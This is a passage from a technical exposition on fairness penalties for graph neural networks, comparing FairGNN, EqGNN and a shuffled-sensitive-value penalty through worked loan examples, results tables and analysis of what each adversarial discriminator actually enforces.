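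Suppose h is a single number that is 0 for everyone in the first group and −1 or +1, with equal probability, for everyone in the second. Both groups have a mean of zero, so a linear discriminator does no better than chance, even though the absolute value of h always identifies the group. A logistic final layer could turn these values into the following scores.

| Group | h | Share of group | Score ŷ | Prediction |
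|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | No |
| A = 1 | −1 | 50% | 0.23 | No |
| A = 1 | +1 | 50% | 0.60 | Yes |

Nobody in the first group gets a "yes" and half of the second group does, so the parity gap is 50 points. The covariance penalty is also close to zero, because the mean scores are 0.40 and 0.41. If the two scores in the second group were 0.20 and 0.60, the covariance would be exactly zero and the parity gap would still be 50 points.

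Dai and Wang prove that independence implies zero covariance, under the same assumption about the estimates, but they do not present zero covariance as sufficient for independence. They add the penalty mainly to steady the adversarial training. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes penalties of this kind as linear relaxations, which replace the yes-or-no decision in the parity gap with the raw score. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls a constraint on mean scores "fairly weak" and adds one that also matches the groups' variances. The added constraint would rule out the example above, in which only the second group's scores vary. But two groups' scores can have the same mean and variance while different proportions fall above the cut-off.

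A discriminator with a hidden layer could learn to use the size of h, which would remove this particular failure, but a more flexible discriminator is not enough on its own to hide the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained classifiers on tweets against a discriminator with one hidden layer. In one task, the classifier predicted sentiment while the discriminator predicted the author's race from the representation. The groups were of equal size, and the discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the representations and trained a new network with the same architecture, on the same tweets, to predict race. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further test on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In a second task, the new network reached 63.1%.

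With two groups of equal size, a network that predicts A with 56.0% accuracy is itself a classifier with a parity gap of 12 points, and one with 63.1% accuracy has a gap of 26 points. The sentiment classifier could have smaller gaps, since it may not use the same information. But gaps this large were possible with the representation even when the discriminator predicted A no better than chance.

The discriminator in this experiment could have learned the task but had not. During training, the representation shifts whenever the discriminator finds a usable pattern, whereas a new classifier trains on a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg tried much wider discriminators, heavier weights and several discriminators at once, all of which reduced the leak somewhat but did not eliminate it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports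 the same pattern in models that predict age. The discriminator's predictions grew steadily worse during training, yet a plain logistic regression fitted afterwards could still recover much of the information about the attributes.

Low discriminator accuracy during training is therefore poor evidence of independence. Testing h with a new classifier, as Bose and Hamilton did, is better, but this too gives only a lower bound on how well the sensitive attribute can be predicted from h. Their classifier also had no more capacity than the discriminator.

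### Training that misses the optimum

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that their game converges if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update. The proof also assumes that each update changes the generator's distribution directly. In practice, training changes the networks' weights, and the discriminator takes only a few steps between generator updates.

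Adversarial training can cycle without reaching a solution. In a simple game, one player chooses x to lower the product xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if the players take turns making small gradient steps, x and y circle around it and never settle there. Each step is sensible given the other player's current position, but that position then changes. Similarly, the graph network can hide one pattern while bringing back another that the discriminator has stopped using.

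To limit this problem, Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminator five times for every update of the main model, which they found necessary to give the main model a useful signal. Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty. Its gradient does not depend on a second network, so it still pulls the groups' mean scores together when the discriminator is uninformative.

FairGNN was still sensitive to its settings and software. In Dai and Wang's tests of different weights, a stronger adversarial penalty reduced ΔSP only up to a point, after which the gap grew again. If training had found a true optimum, more weight on L_A could not have increased the divergence between the groups, so the growth suggests that it had not. According to the page for Dai and Wang's published code, the version of DGL, the graph library the code uses, "can affect the results a lot". Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable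 Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, report instability in a later group of adversarial methods, which also mask features, and propose to limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

### The original experiments

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA, using both a GCN and a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They assumed that A was known for only a small number of nodes and used estimates for the rest.

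On Pokec-z, FairGNN's penalties cut the plain GCN's ΔSP from 9.9 to 0.9 points and its ΔEO from 9.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 70.2% to 70.0%. On the other two graphs and with the attention network, both gaps also fell below 2 points, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. The Pokec results are stronger evidence than the NBA results because NBA's test set is so small.

The two older methods in the comparison, adversarial debiasing and Bose and Hamilton's filters, each reached an accuracy of about 65 to 66% on Pokec-z, with parity gaps of roughly 2 to 3 points. Most of FairGNN's large lead in accuracy over them has little to do with fairness. The debiasing baseline didn't use message passing, and a plain perceptron with no fairness penalty had an accuracy of only 65.3% on the same graph, so adversarial debiasing reduced accuracy very little there either. FairGNN's contribution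 was to keep the extra accuracy that a GCN gets from the edges while removing most of the extra parity gap that comes with it.

These figures are good evidence that FairGNN can bring the predictions close to independence on the Pokec graphs, but they do not establish that h itself is independent of A, which is what the theorem is about. The results have also been hard to match, and Singer and Radinsky got weaker ones when they reran FairGNN for comparison.

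### Independence and not separation

None of FairGNN's penalties uses the true label Y. L_A compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, and L_R compares the two groups' mean scores. Separation would require comparing members of the two groups who have the same Y.

If base rates differ, a FairGNN at its theoretical optimum would have to violate separation or be useless, because of the base-rate conflict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for scores as well as yes-or-no predictions.

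Equal base rates remove the conflict but do not make FairGNN's penalties enforce separation. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and h is a single yes-or-no signal that matches Y for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, regardless of the value of Y. The signal is positive for half of each group, so h is independent of A, and both L_A and L_R are at their minimum. But a lender who follows the signal approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in the first group and 60% in the second, with false positive rates of 10% and 40%. In an extreme version from He and colleagues, h records only whether A and Y differ. Then h alone contains no information about A, but h and Y together determine A.

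They found a milder form of this in chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After they equalised the mean representations of images with and without a tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They applied the eraser to finished representations rather than during training, but it had the same purpose as FairGNN's linear discriminator.

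FairGNN also reduced ΔEO, perhaps because the plain model gave one group higher scores at both values of Y. If so, pulling the groups' scores together would tend to narrow the difference in true positive rates as well. But the penalty doesn't guarantee this, and a small ΔEO doesn't establish separation.

To target separation, the discriminator must take the true label into account, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's did on the Adult dataset. Singer and Radinsky describe their EqGNN as the first method to train graph neural networks for equalised odds.

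## EqGNN: comparing real sensitive values with values drawn given the label

EqGNN trains a graph neural network against a discriminator, as FairGNN does, but its discriminator receives two sensitive values for each node, the real one and a randomly drawn dummy value A′, and predicts which is real instead of predicting A. The idea comes from a method for tabular data introduced in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020).

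### Dummy values drawn given the label

The dummy values come from P(A|Y), the distribution of A among people with the same true label. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 50 of the 100 people in group A = 0 would repay, compared with 30 of the 100 in group A = 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant who would repay belongs to group 1:

P(A = 1 | Y = 1) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375.

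The same calculation for applicants who would default gives 0.35/0.60 = 0.583. This result and the earlier 37.5% are the shares 70/120 and 30/80, so counting is enough to find the probabilities when A and Y have only a few values. Every applicant who would repay gets A′ = 1 with probability 37.5%, and every applicant who would default with probability 58.3%, regardless of their real group and the lender's decision.

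Because the draw ignores the decision, Ŷ and A′ are independent within each label. Romano and colleagues prove that a model satisfies separation exactly when (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, A′, Y) have the same distribution. The two distributions are

real: P(ŷ | a, y) · P(a | y) · P(y),

dummy: P(ŷ | y) · P(a | y) · P(y).

They are equal for every combination of values only if P(ŷ | a, y) = P(ŷ | y), which is the definition of separation.

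The lender in the example had a ΔEO of zero but false positive rates of 40% and 10%. For each kind of applicant, the next table compares the real number of group 1 members with the average number that the dummy values would give.

| True label | Decision | Applicants | Real A = 1 | Dummy A′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | Approved | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Y = 1 | Rejected | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Y = 0 | Approved | 27 | 7 | 15.75 |
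| Y = 0 | Rejected | 93 | 63 | 54.25 |

The columns match for applicants who would repay and differ for those who would default, the group for which the lender violates separation. A discriminator can use the difference. If an approved applicant who would default has the value 0, that value is real with probability 20/(20 + 11.25) = 64%.

### The penalty on tabular data

Romano and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the real triples from the dummy ones, and train the model to make them indistinguishable. By the same argument as for FairGNN, if the discriminator is perfect, the penalty measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only under separation. Because the discriminator takes A as an input instead of predicting it, the same design works when A is continuous.

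Adversarial training needs delicate tuning, so they add a second penalty on the difference between Cov(Ŷ, A) and Cov(Ŷ, A′). By the law of total covariance,

Cov(Ŷ, A) − Cov(Ŷ, A′) = E[Cov(Ŷ, A | Y)].

FairGNN's covariance penalty pushes the whole of Cov(Ŷ, A) towards zero. EqGNN's term ignores the part due to different base rates and penalises only the average covariance within labels. A value of zero does not establish separation, because violations in different labels can cancel. Among the loan applicants, the term would be zero if group 1's mean score were 0.14 higher than group 0's for those who would repay and 0.09 lower for those who would default.

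The method also needs an estimate of P(A|Y). Sohn, Song and Lin (2024), in *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, argue that P(A|Y) is hard to estimate well when A combines several attributes, some of them continuous. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, avoid this problem by reshuffling the real values of A among people. Their shuffle requires P(Y|A) instead, which is easier to estimate because Y is a single variable.

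With a perfect discriminator, the penalty would still be lowest under separation even if the sampler were inaccurate, provided that every group had some chance of being drawn within each label. If the dummy values had the wrong shares, the discriminator could beat chance from A and Y alone, but changing the model would not affect that part of the discriminator's success. Sampler errors do affect the covariance term, because wrong shares change Cov(Ŷ, A′) and therefore the target.

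Romano and colleagues also use dummy values to check their models with a significance test. A network learns to predict Ŷ from A and Y, and the test compares its error on the real values of A with its error on many sets of dummy values. If the error is clearly lower on the real values, A contains information about Ŷ beyond what Y contains, and the p-value is small.

In a simulated regression task in which 90% of people belonged to the majority group, an ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, with a p-value of 0.001. With the penalty, the errors were 3.35 and 3.07, and the p-value was 0.452. The penalty reduced the minority's error but raised the overall error from 2.29 to 3.33. The increase can be much smaller if the model may use A. In another simulation by Romano and colleagues, the penalty raised the error from 1.03 to 1.06 when the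 model received A and from 1.10 to 1.30 when it did not.

On real data about medical care, violent crime and nursery-school applications, the p-values with the penalty were spread across the range from 0 to 1, as they would be under separation. This is fairly weak evidence, since a high p-value means only that the test found no violation. Romano and colleagues also tuned every method once on each full dataset, including the people later used for testing, which they acknowledge makes the results somewhat optimistic. They also say that their regression and multi-class models lack "any formal guarantee" of separation.

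### EqGNN's training procedure

Singer and Radinsky adapt this method to graphs and change the discriminator's task. Before training, a sampler estimates P(A|Y) by counting. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The classifier, which consists of two GCN layers and a final layer, computes h and Ŷ for every node.
2. The sampler draws a new A′ for every node from P(A|Y).
3. For each node, a random bit sets the order of the two values, either (A, A′) or (A′, A).
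4. The discriminator, another network with two GCN layers, receives the graph and each node's Y, ordered pair, Ŷ and h. For each node, it outputs the probability D that the pair is in the swapped order.
5. One gradient step changes the classifier to make the discriminator's guesses worse, while also lowering the task loss and the covariance term.
6. One gradient step changes the discriminator to make its guesses better.

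The classifier's objective is

L_task + λ(L_adv + γL_cov),

where L_cov is the covariance term from the tabular method and

L_adv = E[log D(Y, A′, A, Ŷ, h)] + E[log(1 − D(Y, A, A′, Ŷ, h))].

Singer and Radinsky call the discriminator's loss the permutation loss. L_adv equals −log 4 when the discriminator can only guess, as in FairGNN. In practice, the classifier's step pushes the discriminator towards the wrong answer instead of lowering L_adv directly. This has the same aim but gives a stronger gradient when the discriminator is confident and right.

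Training stops when the combined loss on the validation nodes has not improved for 50 epochs, and the final model is the one from the epoch with the lowest loss. This rule is risky in adversarial training because the loss can be low either because the classifier is fair or because the discriminator is weak.

### What pairing adds

An ordinary discriminator classifies one sensitive value at a time as real or not. Singer and Radinsky compare pairing a real value with a drawn one to putting a real coin beside a fake, which makes the fake easier to spot. They tested the idea on artificial pairs of points in the plane.

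In the shift test, each pair consists of a random point and the same point moved 0.1 to the right. The two clouds of points overlap almost completely, but the moved point is always the one further right in its pair. In the rotation test, the second point is the first one rotated by 90 degrees around the origin. Both clouds then have exactly the same distribution, so no method that uses only single points can tell them apart. Within a pair, the direction of the rotation shows which point came first.

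Singer and Radinsky trained four classifiers on 10,000 pairs, tested them on another 10,000 and averaged the p-values over five runs. A low p-value means the classifier detected a difference.

| Test | t-test on single points | Classifier on single points | Paired t-test | Permutation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |

The paired t-test fails on rotation because it relies on an average difference, and the average difference between a point and its rotated copy is zero.

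The principle is sound, although some of the figures are odd. With 10,000 points per cloud, a shift of 0.1 would give a t-statistic of about 7 in a t-test on the horizontal coordinate, so an unpaired test should detect it easily. Singer and Radinsky also describe the permutation classifier as linear, but a strictly linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would stay at chance in the rotation test, because both orders have the same mean. Their classifier was presumably more flexible.

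More importantly, these tests differ from EqGNN's task because their second point is a function of the first, and pairing works by exposing that relationship. In EqGNN, the sampler draws A′ independently of A within each label, so there is no such relationship to find.

The difference is easiest to see with a perfect discriminator that looks at one node at a time. If a node's two values are 1 and 0, the odds that the 1 is real are

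The ratio [P(A = 1 | h, Y) / P(A = 0 | h, Y)] ÷ [P(A = 1 | Y) / P(A = 0 | Y)] compares the odds that A = 1 given both h and Y with the odds given Y alone.

For an approved defaulter in the loan example, with the decision in place of h, this is (7/20) ÷ (70/50) = 0.25, so the 0 is real with probability 80%, compared with 64% from seeing the 0 alone. The higher probability comes from the same information, since it combines the odds that an unpaired discriminator would give for each value. *ComGAN* (2023) derives a similar relation for image generation, where the best discriminator for comparing two images subtracts one ordinary discriminator's score from the other's. When a node's two values are the same, which happens for 53% of applicants who would repay, their order contains no information.

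With or without pairing, a perfect discriminator does no better than chance only when P(A = 1 | h, Y) = P(A = 1 | Y). In that case h is independent of A within each label, which is sufficient for separation. Pairing therefore doesn't change what the penalty enforces in theory, and any advantage must come from its effect on training in practice.

### The results on Pokec and NBA

Singer and Radinsky tested EqGNN on three tasks. Pokec-gender and Pokec-region use the same graph of 67,796 Pokec users but differ in the sensitive attribute. Their label is one of three job categories: education or student; services, trade or construction; and unemployed. The NBA task uses 355 basketball players and the usual two salary classes. Singer and Radinsky used half of the nodes for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits for the Pokec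 tasks and 40 for NBA.

The comparison includes a GCN without a penalty, FairGNN, and "Debias", a graph version of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method in which the discriminator predicts A from Y and Ŷ. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Task | Method | ΔEO | ΔSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-gender | GCN | 12.3 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 65.1 ± 0.2 |
| | FairGNN | 13.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 65.2 ± 0.2 |
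| | Debias | 11.1 ± 0.7 | 8.1 ± 0.6 | 65.0 ± 0.2 |
| | EqGNN | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 65.4 ± 0.2 |
| Pokec-region | GCN | 17.3 ± 1.2 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 64.9 ± 0.2 |
| | FairGNN | 17.2 ± 1.2 | 8.2 ± 0.5 | 64.1 ± 0.3 |
| | Debias | 15.8 ± 1.1 | 7.1 ± 0.4 | 63.1 ± 0.3 |
| | EqGNN | 11.2 ± 1.3 | 4.1 ± 0.5 | 65.1 ± 0.3 |
| NBA | GCN | 25.9 ± 2.0 | 9.3 ± 1.4 | 72.9 ± 0.8 |
| | FairGNN | 24.9 ± 1.9 | 8.0 ± 1.1 | 71.6 ± 1.0 |
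| | Debias | 24.0 ± 1.6 | 8.0 ± 1.0 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |
| | EqGNN | 22.1 ± 2.1 | 7.0 ± 1.2 | 72.7 ± 0.9 |

EqGNN has the smallest gaps on all three tasks and loses almost no accuracy. Compared with the plain GCN, it reduces ΔEO by about a quarter on Pokec-gender, a third on Pokec-region and a seventh on NBA. But the remaining gaps are large. On Pokec-region, there is typically a job category that the model recognises correctly 11 percentage points more often in one region than in the other. This is down from 17 points for the plain GCN, but it is not close to separation. Larger values of λ reduced the gaps further but lowered accuracy.

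Singer and Radinsky's ΔEO is the largest gap, over all labels, in how often the groups receive the correct prediction. With two labels this is the full equalised-odds gap, but with three it doesn't measure how the errors are distributed between the wrong labels. If the model correctly labelled 70% of students in both regions, but labelled the rest as unemployed in one region and as working in trade in the other, the gap for students would be zero despite a clear violation of separation. The Pokec figures are therefore lower bounds on the full violation.

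The NBA figures have the opposite problem, because sampling noise inflates them. The test set has about 89 players, about 22 of them from overseas, or about 11 per salary class. By a rough calculation, a model with 73% accuracy in every group and class would still show an average ΔEO of about 17 points. Most of the 22 to 26 points in the table could therefore be noise, and EqGNN's improvement of 3.8 points is about the size of the two error margins combined.

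ΔSP also fell, by half on both Pokec tasks, even though EqGNN doesn't target independence. In the published version, Singer and Radinsky explain this by saying that the two targets need not conflict when there are more than two labels. That makes it possible to improve both but does not explain why both improved. A more likely reason is that the groups have similar shares of each job category. If so, equal prediction rates within each category would also make the overall rates nearly equal.

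In this comparison, FairGNN barely changed either gap on Pokec-region and increased both on Pokec-gender, whereas Dai and Wang had reported gaps below 2 points on their own Pokec graphs. In the preprint, Singer and Radinsky write that they validated FairGNN's low performance with Dai and Wang, and that the earlier results rested on a single validation run. In the published version, they write that they reproduced the low performance with the original code and datasets, using different random seeds. Their table is not a direct replication, though, since it uses three labels instead of two, assumes that A is known for every node, and takes the worst label for both gaps.

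### Which parts of the method matter

Singer and Radinsky also trained EqGNN with other discriminator losses. In "Unpaired", the discriminator receives one sensitive value at a time, as in the work of Romano and colleagues. "Paired difference" compares the discriminator's scores for the real and dummy values. In "Permutation without h", the discriminator receives every input except the node representation.

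| Task | Discriminator loss | ΔEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-gender | Unpaired | 10.9 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 0.4 |
| | Paired difference | 10.5 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 0.7 |
| | Permutation without h | 11.4 ± 0.9 | 66.0 ± 0.4 |
| | Permutation | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 65.4 ± 0.2 |
| Pokec-region | Unpaired | 15.5 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 0.4 |
| | Paired difference | 13.5 ± 2.1 | 62.9 ± 0.5 |
| | Permutation without h | 16.5 ± 1.8 | 65.2 ± 0.2 |
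| | Permutation | 11.2 ± 1.3 | 65.1 ± 0.3 |
| NBA | Unpaired | 22.7 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 1.1 |
| | Paired difference | 25.1 ± 1.8 | 72.7 ± 0.7 |
| | Permutation without h | 22.4 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 0.9 |
| | Permutation | 22.1 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 0.9 |

The permutation loss clearly beats the unpaired loss on Pokec-region. On Pokec-gender, the advantage is within the error margins, and on NBA the two have almost the same ΔEO. Since both losses have the same theoretical optimum, the difference on Pokec-region is presumably because the permutation loss is easier to train with.

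Access to h seems to matter at least as much. Without it, the permutation loss leaves gaps of 11.4 and 16.5 points on the Pokec tasks, slightly larger than Debias's 11.1 and 15.8, though accuracy is one to two points higher. Debias's discriminator did not receive h either. The experiments therefore do not show that dummy values reduce the gaps more than predicting A from the same inputs would. A version of Debias whose discriminator received h would have been the natural comparison.

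The covariance term's contribution is also unclear. Singer and Radinsky tried γ = 0 and γ = 50 and chose 50 for all three tasks, but the comparison of losses doesn't include the covariance term alone. The term acts directly on the predictions and needs no discriminator, so it could account for much of the improvement.

### A discriminator that sees the graph

The theory so far assumes that the discriminator uses only one node's inputs at a time. EqGNN's discriminator is itself a graph network, and with two GCN layers its prediction for a node can depend on the inputs of all nodes up to two steps away. The method's definition implies that this causes a difficulty, but the experiments do not test for it.

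Real sensitive values cluster on the graph, but the sampler draws each dummy value separately. On Pokec-region, 95% of edges connect users from the same region. With dummy values, only about 54% of edges would connect users with the same value. A discriminator that received the whole graph could therefore distinguish real values from dummy ones from the edges alone, even if the classifier gave every node the same prediction.

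*PacGAN* (2017) deliberately uses a similar effect in image generation. Its discriminator takes several images as input at once, so it can detect a lack of variety that no single image would reveal. Similarly, a graph discriminator can detect a lack of clustering among dummy values, even when each value is plausible by itself.

Shuffling each pair separately makes this harder but does not prevent it. When a neighbour's two values agree, its real value is known, and this happens for about half of the neighbours on Pokec-region. For example, if a node's two values are 1 and 0 and a neighbour's are both 1, the neighbour's real value is 1, so the node's is probably 1 too. Guessing this way would be right roughly 95% of the time without using Ŷ or h.

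The classifier therefore cannot reduce a perfect graph discriminator to chance. To see what the penalty rewards instead, let N be the part of the graph that the discriminator sees around a node, and let "order" be the random bit that it has to guess. With a perfect discriminator,

L_adv = −log 4 + 2 · I(order; pairs_N, Y_N, edges_N) + 2 · I(order; h_N | pairs_N, Y_N, edges_N).

The middle term is the information the discriminator learns from clustering, which the classifier cannot affect. The last term is the information the representations add. The penalty is smallest when the last term is zero, meaning that the representations around a node contain no information about which of its values is real beyond what the surrounding labels, edges and pairs already provide.

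This condition does not guarantee separation. Suppose every applicant has one friend, always from the same group, and friends' labels are independent within each group. In one group 60% would repay, in the other 30%, and the model approves an applicant exactly when the friend would repay. Among applicants with the same true label, it approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. A discriminator that received only one node at a time would detect this difference. But the graph discriminator already has the friend's label, so the model's decision adds no information, and L_adv is at its minimum despite a separation violation of 30 points. The covariance term would still penalise this model.

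Separation doesn't guarantee the minimum either. Suppose edges are independent of group membership and each node's h records its friend's sensitive value. A node's h then contains no information about its own group, so separation holds. But the friend's h records the node's own value, so the graph discriminator can recover it from there.

Clustering also weakens the penalty. If a node's two values differ and the discriminator is given only the node, its label and the pair, both orders are equally likely, and h can reveal up to one bit of information. If clustering already makes the discriminator 95% certain of the order, h can reveal only about 0.29 bits more, so removing information about A from h does little to reduce the classifier's loss.

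EqGNN's actual discriminator is much less capable than this ideal one. Pokec users have about 18 neighbours on average, so the order of a node's own pair has little weight in a GCN layer's average and is easily obscured by the neighbours' randomly ordered pairs. This makes it harder for the discriminator to exploit clustering, but also to detect true violations of separation.

The results do not suggest that clustering is the main obstacle. EqGNN reduced ΔEO most on Pokec-region, where clustering is strongest, and less on Pokec-gender, where only 45% of edges connect users of the same gender. The covariance term, which ignores the edges, may account for much of the reduction on Pokec-region.

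A simple remedy would be a discriminator without message passing, so that its optimum requires h to be independent of A within each label. Another would be to draw dummy values that cluster like the real ones, but this requires a model of how A and Y are jointly distributed over the graph.

The proofs for tabular data assume that nodes are independent, and neither remedy makes them so. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) explains how two variables that each cluster on a network can appear to be associated when they are not. For example, suppose 10,000 users with the same label form 20 communities of 500, ten in each group, and everyone in a community gets nearly the same score. If the communities' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to A, the groups' mean scores will typically differ by about 0.04. If the users'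 scores varied independently with the same standard deviation, the difference would be closer to 0.002.

A discriminator would treat such a chance difference as unfairness, and the classifier would learn to remove it from the training nodes, which may not reduce the gap on another graph. Giving the discriminator more information about the network is unlikely to solve this, because *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* (2026) notes that adjusting for network covariates generally does not eliminate such associations. Romano and colleagues' significance test has the same weakness on a graph. Its dummy values do not cluster, so they produce smaller chance differences than the real values do, and the test would report violations of separation too often.

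## The random-sampler penalty: dummy values drawn without regard to the label

EqGNN draws each node's dummy value from P(A|Y), so its sampler must first learn how A is distributed within each label. Sohn and colleagues draw dummy values from P(A) instead, which only requires shuffling the real values among people. They used these values in two penalties, one for independence and one for separation, and tested both on tabular data. Zhang and colleagues later combined penalties for independence and separation in a graph learner, EAGNN.

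### Shuffled values for independence

In each training step, the model computes a score Ŷ for every person in a small batch, without receiving A. A random shuffle of the batch's sensitive values then gives everyone a dummy value A′. A discriminator D takes a score together with one sensitive value and estimates the probability that the value is real. The penalty is

L_ind = E[log D(Ŷ, A)] + E[log(1 − D(Ŷ, A′))].

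The discriminator takes one or more steps to raise L_ind, and the model then takes one step to lower L_task + λ·L_ind.

Shuffling the sensitive values breaks any link between them and people's scores, but preserves the overall distribution of each. Sohn and colleagues prove that, for a score ŷ and a sensitive value a, the best discriminator's odds that the value is real rather than shuffled are P(ŷ|a)/P(ŷ). These odds equal 1 for every pair exactly when Ŷ is independent of A, in which case all groups have the same positive rate at any cut-off on the score.

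The lender in the earlier example has 100 applicants in each group, with base rates of 60% and 30%. Its decisions satisfy separation but have a parity gap of 18 points.

| Decision | Sensitive value | Real count | Average count after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 56 | 47 |
| Approved | 1 | 38 | 47 |
| Rejected | 0 | 44 | 53 |
| Rejected | 1 | 62 | 53 |

If the discriminator receives an approval with the value 0, that value is real with probability 56/(56 + 47) = 54%.

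With a perfect discriminator, L_ind equals −log 4 + 2·JSD, as in FairGNN, but JSD is now the divergence between the real pairs (Ŷ, A) and the shuffled pairs (Ŷ, A′). This changes how much a given divergence limits the parity gap. If the two groups make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the population, Pinsker's inequality gives

ΔSP ≤ √(2·JSD) / (2π₀π₁).

In the example, the divergence is 0.0041 and the limit is 18.1 points, just above the actual gap. If the second group were a tenth of the applicants, the same divergence would allow a gap of up to 50 points. The penalty can therefore be small even when the model treats a small group very differently. FairGNN's discriminator loss, as Dai and Wang write it, avoids this by averaging over each group separately and giving the two averages equal weight.

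D takes A as an input, as in Romano and colleagues' method, so the same formula works when A is an age or a list of several attributes.

### Weights for separation

For separation, the discriminator also receives Y. Shuffled values alone would then make the wrong comparison, because A′ is independent of Y and A usually is not. Sohn and colleagues correct for this by weighting the dummy values:

L_sep = E[log D(Ŷ, A, Y)] + E[β(A′, Y) · log(1 − D(Ŷ, A′, Y))],

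where

β(a, y) = P(a, y) / (P(a)P(y)).

The weight is above 1 for combinations of A and Y that are more common in the real data than after shuffling, and below 1 for the others. In the lender's case, each group makes up half of the applicants and 45% of applicants would repay, so β(0, 1) = 0.30/(0.5 × 0.45) = 1.33.

| True label | Sensitive value | Real count | Average count after shuffling | β |
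|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 0 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| Y = 1 | 1 | 30 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Y = 0 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 0.73 |
| Y = 0 | 1 | 70 | 55 | 1.27 |

Multiplying each shuffled count by its weight restores the real count. The lender approves 72 applicants who would repay, 48 from the first group and 24 from the second. Shuffling changes these counts to 36 and 36, and weighting changes them back to 48 and 24. The weighted dummy values therefore match the real ones, as they should for a lender who satisfies separation.

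With these weights, the best discriminator's odds become P(ŷ|a, y)/P(ŷ|y), which equal 1 everywhere if and only if separation holds. The weighted dummy values have the same distribution as values drawn from P(A|Y), so against a perfect discriminator the penalty is the same as the one Romano and colleagues use, and the two methods differ only in what they must estimate.

If A and Y take only a few values, counting gives β. Otherwise, Sohn and colleagues first train another network to distinguish real pairs (A, Y) from shuffled ones. If this network assigns a pair probability q of being real, the pair's weight is q/(1 − q). In a test with two yes-or-no variables, all four estimated weights were within about 1% of the true ones, although counting would have been enough.

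They argue that β is easier to learn than a sampler for P(A|Y), because a sampler has to generate realistic combinations of attributes while β requires only a classifier. Bayes' rule supports this, since β also equals P(y|a)/P(y). If Y is binary, any well-calibrated model that predicts Y from A therefore provides the weights.

### Why inaccurate weights do little harm

Sohn and colleagues repeated their separation experiments with β = 1 for everyone, which removes the correction. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness hardly changed. They present this as an empirical finding and still regard the correct β as necessary to guarantee separation in theory. However, the penalty is lowest under separation for any positive weights, just as it is with an inaccurate sampler for P(A|Y).

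With weights β̂, the best discriminator's odds are

[P(ŷ|a, y) / P(ŷ|y)] · [β(a, y) / β̂(a, y)].

Training the model cannot change the second factor. L_sep is lowest when Ŷ gives the discriminator no information beyond A and Y, which requires the first factor to be the same for every ŷ. Since P(ŷ|a, y) and P(ŷ|y) both sum to one over ŷ, this constant value must be 1, which is the condition for separation.

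In the lender example with β̂ = 1, the value 0 carried by an applicant who would repay is real with probability 48/(48 + 36) = 57% if the applicant is approved and 12/(12 + 9) = 57% if rejected. The discriminator beats chance, but knowing the decision doesn't improve its accuracy. Changing the model's decisions therefore wouldn't reduce the divergence, whose minimum is about 0.012 instead of zero.

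Wrong weights can still matter because the model minimises the penalty together with the task loss. They change how strongly the penalty discourages violations in each combination of A and Y. For small violations, an expansion of the penalty around separation shows that setting β̂ = 1 multiplies the strength by

2 / (1 + β(a, y)).

In the lender's case, this factor ranges from 0.86 to 1.20, so omitting the weights has about the effect of a modest change in λ. The omission would matter more if a group made up 5% of the population but half of the people with some label. The correct weight for those people would then be 10, and leaving it out would reduce the penalty on small violations for them by about 80%. The argument also assumes a perfect discriminator. A weaker one may use much of its capacity on the relation between A and Y and miss violations of separation.

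The same reasoning applies to a discrepancy in the published method. Sohn and colleagues' formula for the separation weight uses the dummy value A′, but their printed algorithm uses each person's real A. The printed version does not restore the real group shares, but its penalty is still lowest exactly when separation holds.

### Error bounds and the independence of samples

Sohn and colleagues also bound the error that comes from training on a finite sample. Let d be the value of L_task + λ·L_ind in the whole population, and suppose that training finds the exact minimum of the same quantity on a sample of n people. Then, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the trained model's d exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

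4C_task + 2λF₁C_disc + 2(F₂ + λF₃)·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

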